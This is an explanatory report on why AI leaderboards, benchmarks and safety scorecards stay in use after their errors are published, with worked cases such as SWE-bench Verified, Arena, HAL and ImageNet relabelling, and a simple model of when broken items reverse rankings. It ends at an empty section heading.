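# Why flawed AI leaderboards and safety scorecards persist after their errors are known

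## What AI benchmarks, leaderboards and safety scorecards are, and who relies on them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI system's answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by score. A safety scorecard is a published grade or ranking of AI companies' safety practices. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word benchmark to land surveying, where surveyors used a groove in a surface as a fixed point for measuring heights.

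Benchmark results have influenced funding for AI and interest in it for decades. In 1987 a speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the AI methods of the day could not beat plain statistical ones, which contributed to the field's loss of funding. In 2012 a neural network (a program that learns from examples) easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, and interest in AI returned, as Quanta Magazine recounted in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

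Many of the measures now in use contain errors. Researchers have publicly documented some of these errors with evidence that anyone can check, but people have kept using the measures.

### From a bug report to a place in a table

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the programming benchmark *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from twelve popular Python projects. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved an issue (a user's report of a bug or request for a feature), and it altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

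One task concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function kernS, which turns typed text into a formula, crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The AI system receives that report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the repair, and it must edit the code to stop the crash. A program then runs tests, which the system never sees, on the edited code. One test, which SymPy's developers added when they fixed the bug, checks that kernS returns the right formula for that input. Others check that the edit has not broken anything that worked before; the median task has 51 of these. The system passes the task if every test passes and gets no credit otherwise.

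The score is the percentage of tasks passed. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, scored 1.96%. A year later OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks for unfair tests and vague instructions, and released 500 that passed the screening, including the SymPy task. Each task in the new set is worth 0.2 percentage points, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that the company's model GPT-4o passed 166 of them, or 33.2%.

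Leaderboards rank models by their percentage scores. In a table that the website Steel.dev compiled from developers' own figures, GPT-5.2 is ninth with 80.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is tenth with 79.6%, a difference of two tasks on a full run of 500. Two models share thirteenth place with 78.0%, and GLM-5 is fifteenth with 77.8%. If either of the two had failed one more task, it would have tied with GLM-5.

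The figures in such a table do not always come from the same test. A model needs software around it, called a scaffold, to open files, run commands and submit an edit, and the scaffold can matter more than the model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one scaffold and 28.3% with another on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. Testers also differ in which tasks they run. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The official SWE-bench site addresses the difference in scaffolds by showing, by default, results on the 500 tasks from models that all ran in the same environment.

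### Answer key, grader, contamination, construct validity

The hidden tests in the SymPy task are its answer key, meaning the stored answers or tests used to mark a system's output. An answer key can be wrong. The Decoder described a task in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark from the company Scale AI. The task's instructions called for a single space, but the hidden test accepted only two spaces, so a system that followed the instructions would fail.

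The grader is whatever compares the output with the key. In SWE-bench, it is a program that runs tests. When answers are free text, the grader is often another AI model, because comparing characters would mark "one half" wrong if the key said "0.5". Changing the grader can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed largely the same.

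Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Developers train models on large amounts of public text and code, and the SWE-bench tasks and their solutions are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Google's model Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identification number of a task about usernames in the web framework Django. The model produced details of the task description and the exact correction, including the line numbers. Passing that task would be weak evidence that the model can repair code it has not seen before.

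Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A benchmark can have a perfect answer key, a reliable grader and no contamination, and still lack construct validity. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) criticized researchers for treating scores on ImageNet and on GLUE, a set of language tests, as progress in "visual understanding" or "language understanding" in general. SWE-bench Verified has a similar gap. Its tasks come from twelve Python projects, and OpenAI's reviewers estimated that fewer than a tenth of the tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. Treating the score as a measure of software engineering in general therefore goes well beyond what the benchmark tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, recommends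 that benchmark makers define what they want to measure and then measure only that.

### Four kinds of measure

SWE-bench is a fixed test set. University researchers make many of these, and companies make others. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago created SWE-bench, and OpenAI worked with them to make the Verified version. The SWE-bench site thanks Open Philanthropy, Amazon's cloud business AWS, the computing company Modal, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic for their support. OpenAI and Anthropic also develop models that the benchmark ranks. It ranks each model together with its scaffold, and the developer often runs the test and reports the result itself.

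An arena ranks models by human votes. On the largest, Arena (formerly LMArena), a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. There is no answer key. The vote records which answer a person preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer. To turn votes into a table, Arena fits a statistical model in which each AI model has a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B is

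1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The ratings in the table are those that best fit all the recorded votes. Under the rating formula, voters can be expected to prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time. A 10-point lead lowers that to about 51%, but the model still ranks higher. Arena's published rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require at least 1,000 votes before a model can appear in the table.

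Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. Voters pay nothing, and its income comes from selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Some of its customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks. These sales had reached an annualised 100 million dollars by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The rest of Arena's money comes from investors, who put in another 200 million dollars in October 2026 at a valuation of 3.1 billion, as the trade site HedgeCo reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

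A composite index averages a model's results on several tests into one number. Artificial Analysis publishes a prominent one, the Intelligence Index, whose version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Within the categories, the tests have different weights, which the company chooses. A gain of ten percentage points on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions, raises a model's index by one point, because that test has a weight of 10%. The same gain on GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents, raises it by half a point. A test of office work partly resembles an arena, but AI models choose the better submission. The company converts the rating from this test to a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging, so a lead of 100 rating points adds three quarters of an index point. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under common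 conditions. It publishes the ranking for free and sells subscriptions to fuller reports.

A safety scorecard grades companies, whereas the other three kinds rank models. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and depends on donations. The institute collects evidence about each developer, such as its published safety policies and its replies to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well the companies manage risk. Scorecards are easily confused with safety tests of models, such as the Alignment Index that Arena released in October 2026, which concerns how AI can depart from human values in real use. A company's models could do well on such a test even if the company had a poor plan for an emergency, which is the sort of weakness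 a scorecard is meant to reveal.

### Who acts on the results

AI laboratories use benchmark scores and rankings to publicize their models and, internally, to assess their risks. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena ranks when they launch a model. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. OpenAI also adopted SWE-bench as one of its tests of whether a model can act autonomously enough to need extra precautions. A benchmark that understates models' abilities could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

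Buyers use leaderboards because testing models in-house is slow and expensive, as The Next Web (2026) noted about Arena in January. Investors and the press follow them too. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* reports that Arena influences funding, launches and publicity. Most people learn about safety scorecard grades through news reports.

Researchers vary more in how much they rely on leaderboards. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. Those who study language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked systems. But five of the eight had known little or nothing about the leaderboards beforehand, and seven chose their models mainly on colleagues' advice. Eight people, most of them doctoral students, are too few to represent the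 profession, but their answers are a reason not to assume that everyone who works with AI consults the rankings.

Regulators have also begun to rely on benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues explain that, under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk", a legal category that brings extra duties. Benchmarks should also inform the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems.

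These parties overlap. OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified, gives money to the SWE-bench project, has models in the rankings, and has used the scores to judge the risks of its own products.

### The question of persistence

An error in a measure is known once someone has published evidence of it that others can check. SWE-bench Verified is a current example of a measure that remains in use after its errors became known. In February 2026 OpenAI published evidence of faulty tests and contamination in the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it, and urged other developers to stop too. The SWE-bench site still publishes a ranking on the same 500 tasks, and Epoch AI still lists the benchmark, with the label "Flawed".

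Why tests contain errors is a separate question from why flawed tests stay in use, and here it is less puzzling. The programmers who wrote SymPy's tests wanted to check one repair to one program, not to set an exam. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) traces many of the faults in such benchmarks to tests written for this kind of purpose. This explains the errors present at release, but not why people keep using a measure after reading about its errors, when they could correct, replace or drop it. A careful test with a few known mistakes may outlast a badly made one by years.

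A score can be "in use" when a laboratory prints it in an announcement, a buyer chooses a product by it, or a law refers to it, and one of these uses can end while the others continue. OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified ended only its own use of the benchmark. An error is "known" when it is on the public record. A buyer who has never heard of the error and a laboratory that published it may both keep using the same table, possibly for different reasons.

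## Which errors change a ranking and which change only the scores

A benchmark's errors are known when someone has published a list of the faulty questions with the right answers, but not when there is only a rumour that a laboratory trained its model on the test. Readers cannot tell from the length of the list whether the ranking is wrong, because some errors lower every model's score by the same amount and others put a weaker model above a stronger one.

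Known errors have four main sources. The simplest is a wrong answer key. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues report one in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems. The question asks how much four girls raised for a carnival. The amounts add up to $2,180, but the key gives $2,280 because its writer added 400 instead of one girl's 300. An ambiguous question has much the same effect, because several answers are defensible but the key accepts only one.

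A faulty grader can mark right answers wrong even when the answer key is correct. The answer to another GSM8K problem is 7 dollars, but the grading program that Truong and colleagues examined accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

The other two sources are contamination and poor construct validity. AIR-Bench, an AI safety benchmark, has an item with poor construct validity. Its prompt, written in heavy slang, asks for a scheming comic-book character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". The item tests whether a model will write a demeaning stereotype of a woman. Models that did not recognize "bird" as slang for a woman wrote about actual birds and scored better.

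### How broken items can reverse an order

A level error shifts the models' scores without changing their order, while an order error changes which models rank above others. A wrong answer key or a faulty grader can cause either kind of error, depending on whether it affects all models' scores equally.

A small model makes this precise. Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's items is broken. An AI system passes a share a of the sound items, which is its true accuracy, and a share g of the broken ones. Its score is

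(1 − e)a + eg.

If 300 of 1,000 items are broken, e = 0.30. System A has a true accuracy of 0.95 and passes 665 of the 700 sound items. System B has a true accuracy of 0.93 and passes 651. If each also passes a fifth of the broken items, both gain 60, and the scores are 72.5% and 71.1%. Both scores are far too low, and A's lead has shrunk from 2 points to 1.4, but this is a level error because A is still ahead.

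Now let B pass a quarter of the broken items, which is 75. Its score rises to 72.6%, and it overtakes A without being any better at the task. B moves ahead as soon as its extra passes on broken items outnumber the 14 sound items that separate the two systems, and 14 out of 300 is about 4.7%. In general, B overtakes A when

g_B − g_A > ((1 − e) / e) × (a_A − a_B).

The right-hand side falls quickly as the share of broken items grows. The table shows how far a weaker system's pass rate on broken items must exceed the stronger system's to overturn a true lead of 2 percentage points or 0.4 points (two tasks on SWE-bench Verified).

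| Share of broken items | To overturn a 2-point lead | To overturn a 0.4-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | impossible | 40 points |
| 5% | 38 points | 7.6 points |
| 10% | 18 points | 3.6 points |
| 30% | 4.7 points | 0.9 points |

A clear lead is safe under almost any assumption if only a few items are broken. If many are, two systems can swap places because of a modest difference in how they score on the broken items.

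Contamination can easily produce that difference. A correct answer usually fails on a broken item, but a system that had seen the stored solution to the SWE-Bench Pro task with the two-space test could reproduce it, including both spaces, and pass. In the example above, B needs to have memorized only 15 more solutions than A, out of 300. Contamination also raises the pass rate on sound items, and deleting every broken item doesn't remove that part of the error.

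### Errors that cost every model the same

MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and AI companies quoted scores on it for years. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released an audit of its answer key. They ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of the questions and found 69 on which all twelve gave the same answer but the key had a different one, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already resolved 34 of these, and Yue and Vance resolved 29 of the other 35. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

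Correcting those 61 keys would raise all twelve scores by the same 1.1 percentage points, so the ranking would not change. But the selection method guarantees this result, because Yue and Vance looked only at questions where the models were unanimous. The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and on 51 of these the twelve models were not unanimous against the key. Any errors that affect the ranking would be among questions like these, where some models may have matched the wrong key and others not. Because these 51 questions are less than 1% of the set, correcting them could reorder models with close scores but not models several points apart.

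An audit of a medical benchmark gives a fairer test, because it also covered questions on which the models disagree. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares twelve models and audits 612 of the questions it put to them: 445 on which the four leading models disagree, 107 that all twelve missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve solved. The auditor was an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. It saw each question, the choices and the answer key, but none of the twelve models' answers, and had to choose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then reviewed every objection.

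Of 136 objections, 125 survived. Only 22 of those concerned an official answer that was plainly wrong. Most of the rest concerned ambiguous questions or a second answer as good as the official one. None of the 125 concerned the 60 questions that every model had answered correctly. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking changed only in that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 86.83%, now led it by 0.31 points.

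All twelve models had missed 65 of the 125 questions, so removing those could not have changed the ranking. The other 60 came from the questions that divided the leading models, so removing them could have changed the ranking, and it did break one tie. An AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models it checks, so the count of 125 is less certain than the effect of removing those questions.

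### How a grader can sink a good model

Truong and colleagues at Stanford University used a method that tends to find errors that can change a ranking. They took the pass-or-fail results of 40 to 91 models on every question in each of nine benchmarks. If a benchmark's average score summarizes ability, a model that does well overall should be more likely than a weaker one to pass any given question. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass is therefore suspect. They measured how closely the results on each question tracked the results on the others, and gave the fifty most suspicious questions in each benchmark to reviewers. For example, two licensed medical professionals checked the medical tests, and one of AIR-Bench's original authors checked AIR-Bench. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the fifty questions (84%) had real flaws.

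When every model fails a question, the results don't vary and can't be correlated with anything, so this method misses many errors that change only the scores. It flags questions on which weaker models do better than stronger ones, which can reverse the models' order.

Revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom of the ranking to second from the top. The paper reports this in one sentence of its introduction, without scores, so the result deserves some caution. The share of bad questions is also unclear. The introduction puts it at about 5%, but the labels used in the analysis mark 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. Stanford HAI's news story *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) misreported the 5% figure, stating that as many as one in twenty *benchmarks*, rather than questions, are invalid.

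A fall of that size is still possible, and the grader is the most likely cause. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions along with the models' answers, they found about 30 invalid. One was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key, and the other 28 or so had grading faults. The grading program took the last number in a model's response as its answer. It did not match "15.0" with "15", and if a model ended by restating a condition from the question, the program marked the number in that condition. These faults depend on how a model writes, so a model that always shows two decimal places may fail dozens of questions that a model using whole numbers passes, even though both did the arithmetic correctly. In the formula, e is about 0.30, and g is close to zero for one model and close to one for another.

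### Hard tests collect wrong labels

When the best models come close to the maximum score, benchmark makers often build a harder test from the items that current models still fail. Models also keep failing items whose answer key is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how much this selection raises the share of broken items.

The study uses ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whose labels two separate teams have rechecked. By the more recent recheck, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet's labels, and kept only the 1,892 images that every classifier got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. The share of wrong labels among the images kept is πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels at the start, c is the share of wrongly labelled images kept, and f is the share of all images kept. Here f is 3.8%,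 which implies that Guo kept about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time Guo tightened the selection enough to halve the number of images kept, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4.

The effect varies across published benchmarks. ImageNet-Hard keeps images that one well-known model could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops, and 32% of its images from ImageNet have no correct label. ImageNet-A also keeps images that a model got wrong, but people then picked out clear images of single objects. About 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. This human check may explain the difference.

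Under the formula, an error share of 32% is roughly high enough for small differences to reverse an order, but the order mostly held. Guo re-scored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard with the corrected labels and compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.93, which means that about 96 of every 100 pairs of models kept their order. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

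The scores themselves depended on how Guo applied the correction. When the correct labels counted in addition to the old ones, the best model rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When only the correct labels counted, it rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it lost the 13% of its earlier successes that had matched wrong labels. The measured error rate can also depend on who checks the labels. The earlier recheck of ImageNet found 15.7% of the labels wrong, and the two teams disagree about 14% of the images.

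### The case for tolerating errors

Most people who consult a leaderboard want to know which model is better. They lose little by ignoring errors that shift all the scores without changing the order. The best evidence for this view comes from image classification.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10. They drew new images from the same sources, gave the labellers the original instructions, and tested a decade's worth of models on the new sets. Researchers had tuned their models against the old test sets for years, so the published scores may have reflected familiarity with those particular images.

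Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed, though, and on ImageNet a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

To the extent that the models lie on a rising straight line, their order stays the same and the fall changes only their scores. The slope is also evidence against the idea that tuning had spoiled the test, because later models would then have lost the most on the new images, and they lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and showed that they could recover the old scores by keeping only the easiest of the candidate images.

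In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks in general, arguing that they contribute rankings to science, not scores. He accepts most criticisms of benchmarks, including that they invite gaming, carry biases and give a distorted picture of what models can do, and he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". But rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with rankings on ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 has only ten classes of tiny pictures, and ImageNet rankings carry over to many other image datasets. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset built from noisy web data, the ranking was the same. Accuracy figures do not carry over in this way, even between similar datasets.

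This is a strong argument, and the medical audit and Guo's results both fit it. It also suggests that people who keep using a flawed benchmark aren't necessarily careless. A researcher choosing between two designs ten points apart on ImageNet would have made the same choice if the labels had been perfect.

### Where the defence fails

Researchers trained the ImageNet models on the same training set, so the models were about equally prepared for the test. Developers train language models on vast collections of web text that differ from company to company and that outsiders cannot see. Hardt accepts that these differences threaten the rankings themselves, since a worse model may score higher just because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it.

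Later work supports both the concern that unequal preparation changes rankings and the remedy of giving every model the same preparation. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematical word problems, so a model that does well on one should do well on the other. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds that models rank differently on the two when tested without further training. The two rankings agreed much better after each model had gone through the same brief round of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Correcting the answer key does not fix this kind of ranking error.

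Rankings that combine many tasks can also change when models are added. Hardt compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates, and points out that adding a few weak models to some popular benchmarks can change the order at the top. The stability of rankings on ImageNet therefore does not show that combined rankings are stable.

Near ties are a problem even for a single well-made test. In the ImageNet replication, the model in first place on the old images dropped to third on the new ones, and the model in fourth place, which had been only 0.4 points behind it, rose to first. AlexNet stayed at number 64. The order was stable across the list as a whole but unstable at the top, where laboratories compete and buyers look. The two-task gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified is also 0.4 points. Treating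 the 500 tasks as a random sample gives a score of 80% a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, before accounting for broken tasks.

Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) re-scored a range of classifiers with corrected labels. For the lower-scoring half of the models, accuracy on the original and corrected labels rose together linearly. Among the best models the correlation was weaker, and several of them agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. For these models, a further gain on the original test may come from matching its mistakes.

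An error can also favour a whole class of models. Guo tested 22 classifiers that had learned from pictures paired with text and never trained on ImageNet's labels. A standard measure of robustness compares a model's score on a difficult test with the score that its ordinary accuracy would predict. These models fell 3.7 points short of the prediction with ImageNet-Hard's published answers, but beat it by 2.1 with corrected answers. A researcher comparing the two approaches to training would therefore draw opposite conclusions depending on which answers were used. The result is uncertain because AI judges supplied many of the corrections. On the half of the test that people had corrected, the models still fell short, by 8.4 points instead of 12.5.

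The defence does little to address construct validity, because a ranking can come out the same on every retest and still rank the models by something other than the quality in its title. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. They had selected these from about 46,000 conference papers with the help of an AI screening program. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. Only 16.0% used error margins or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of most of these papers cannot tell a near tie from a real lead. Pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate,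 but this disagreement is too small to explain the shortage of statistical tests.

Finally, some decisions depend on a model's score rather than its rank, as when OpenAI used SWE-bench to assess its models' risks. Suppose a company promises extra precautions for any model that scores above 75% on a test of dangerous skills. If 30% of the items are broken and no model can pass them, even a perfect model scores only 70%, so the company never takes the precautions. The ranking of the models could still be flawless. On a test of good behaviour, an error that raises scores does the same harm. For a question in AIR-Bench about bookkeeping in a family restaurant, the grader approved any answer that mentioned consulting a professional, whatever else it said. Such an error raises the safety score of every model that has learned to add that advice.

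A fixed threshold can also give unreliable results when the answer key has no errors. The best classifier on the original ImageNet images scored 82.9% on them and 72.2% on new images that Recht and colleagues collected by the same procedure. Under a rule that required 75%, it would have passed on the first set and failed on the second.

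## What happens after an error is published

After someone publicly reports an error in a measure, the people who run it can add a note beside the old number, re-grade the stored answers with a corrected key or grader, withdraw the affected results, replace the test, or stay silent. Adding a note or staying silent leaves every system in the position the error gave it. Repairing the grading program doesn't change the published ranking either, until someone runs the repaired program on the old answers.

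### A note beside an unchanged rank

Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which ranks AI agents, systems that use software tools to complete tasks in many steps. In one of its tests, TAU-bench Airline, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The researchers ran models on this test with three scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which is specific to the test; the Generalist, which they built for any task; and Few-Shot, which gives the model worked examples. Those examples turned out to include tasks from the test itself, so the researchers withdrew the Few-Shot results in December 2025, according to HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline*.

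The other results stayed up. HAL ran nine models with both remaining scaffolds, the Generalist and Tool-Calling. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist trails by 13 points. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to the grader, but a reader could take it to mean that an all-purpose agent is much worse at this job than a specialized one.

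The grader runs only when the agent calls a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist often sends a last message and exits without calling a closing tool. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the signal, so the grader never runs and the software records a zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. When Liu replayed the ungraded conversations from HAL's stored records and applied the test's own rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed its 13-point gap with Tool-Calling.

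Most of that gain comes from tasks that only require looking something up. Under the rule, an agent passes these tasks whenever the database ends up unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%, and in 23 conversations the Generalist had made the required change but received a zero. HAL also warns on another page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, including wrong answers in the answer key. It offers the other 26 as a cleaner set but keeps the original online. Liu's re-grading scores the missing conversations but doesn't correct those faults. The tie is therefore evidence against the published gap, but weaker evidence that the two scaffolds are equally good.

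HAL also publishes the cost of each run. Its logging software recorded some requests to a model twice, and the cost column counted both records. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 show exactly double the true cost and 46 show the right figure. HAL lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but Liu's recount gives $74.99. Because only about half the costs are doubled, the error changes which agents look cheap for their accuracy, a comparison that HAL was set up to provide.

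Liu reported these faults to HAL on 3 September 2026, along with a third, that the stored records mix the grader's actions with the agent's. HAL's team reproduced all three and added notes dated 5 October, which warn that some costs are too high and that readers should not compare the Generalist's scores directly with Tool-Calling's. HAL admitted the faults quickly and fully, but on 3 November it still showed the old costs and scores. It had archived its code in July and paused adding new models, so new runs would not push the old rows out of view. Anyone who downloaded the records or copied a score into a paper before October has the number without the warning.

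Liu also reported the source of the third fault to the developers of TAU-bench, and several other faults to the developers of its successor, τ²-bench. By 3 November no one had replied to either report. A volunteer had written a fix for one of the τ²-bench faults, but the developers had not adopted it. Outsiders can't tell from such silence whether the developers disagree or are busy.

### Re-grading produces a new ranking

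Re-grading can correct an old table without rerunning any system. τ²-bench's developers did this for its banking tasks, announced the change, and published the old and new scores. In Liu's check, no answer went from pass to fail, so scores could only rise. The re-grade still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among the 17 ranked systems and moved the model gemini-3-flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

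Two other re-grades of τ²-bench show how a correction can go wrong. One release changed the marking criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks, but its changelog didn't warn that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved conversations, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped ranks. In four files of telecom results, the re-grading program misread how the agent had been run and rebuilt the tasks without some of the tools. It still produced scores, but they were 59 to 82 points too low.

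A new grader may also be unable to mark old answers. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and re-marked the saved outputs with corrected graders. Attempts that the new graders could not mark kept their old scores, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. One column of results can therefore mix scores from the old and the corrected graders.

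### From SWE-bench to Verified

The SWE-bench tests have been replaced twice since 2023. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 problems, in August 2024 to remove unfair tests, vague descriptions, and tests that failed only because of the computer's setup.

Critics had published relevant evidence long before OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. In 2024 Riddell, Ni and Cohan showed that, on two older coding benchmarks, models did far better on problems resembling their training data (described in Ganhotra 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). In June 2025 *UTBoost* reported that weak tests in SWE-bench let wrong repairs pass, and that adding tests changed the leaderboard's order. Epoch AI had estimated Verified's error rate at 5–10%.

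OpenAI published its own audit on 23 February 2026, eight months after *UTBoost*. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500.

About 49 of the 82 tasks had tests that were too strict. One task is to make a program read Python's type hints, and its tests try to import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions. A correct repair that uses any other name fails. About 26 other tasks had tests that checked for work that wasn't requested. The description of one SymPy task covers a single fault in a function, but the tests also check the repair of two other faults. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

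More than 16.4% of all the benchmark's tasks could be faulty, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. An audit of tasks that a model fails is also unlikely to find tests that pass wrong answers, the fault that *UTBoost* reported.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, according to figures compiled by R&D World (2026). If Anthropic ran all 500 tasks, as Epoch AI says the company did for its later releases, the model passed at least about 60 of the 82. Memorized solutions could explain this. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, in the web framework Django, requires an edit_only parameter that the task description does not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version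 4.1. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months. Another possible explanation is that some of the faulty tests are easier to pass with a good guess than the engineers thought.

### From Verified to Pro, and the retraction

OpenAI advised other developers to replace SWE-bench Verified with Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro until better tests existed. It said Pro was imperfect but showed fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

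On 8 July 2026 OpenAI retracted its advice, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It named no replacement this time and asked for new tests that experienced developers write specifically to measure AI models.

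Criticism of Pro led to action much sooner. Datacurve, a start-up with a rival test called DeepSWE, published an audit of Pro in late May 2026. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, and OpenAI's retraction came about six weeks after Datacurve's audit. The gap between *UTBoost* and the audit of Verified was eight months. The response may have been faster partly because audits have become easier. OpenAI says AI models can now inspect tasks, tests and failed attempts at a scale that used to be impractical. These dates support the view that users can abandon a bad measure quickly, at least when the critics and the users are both large AI companies or firms that supply them.

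### What the laboratories kept printing

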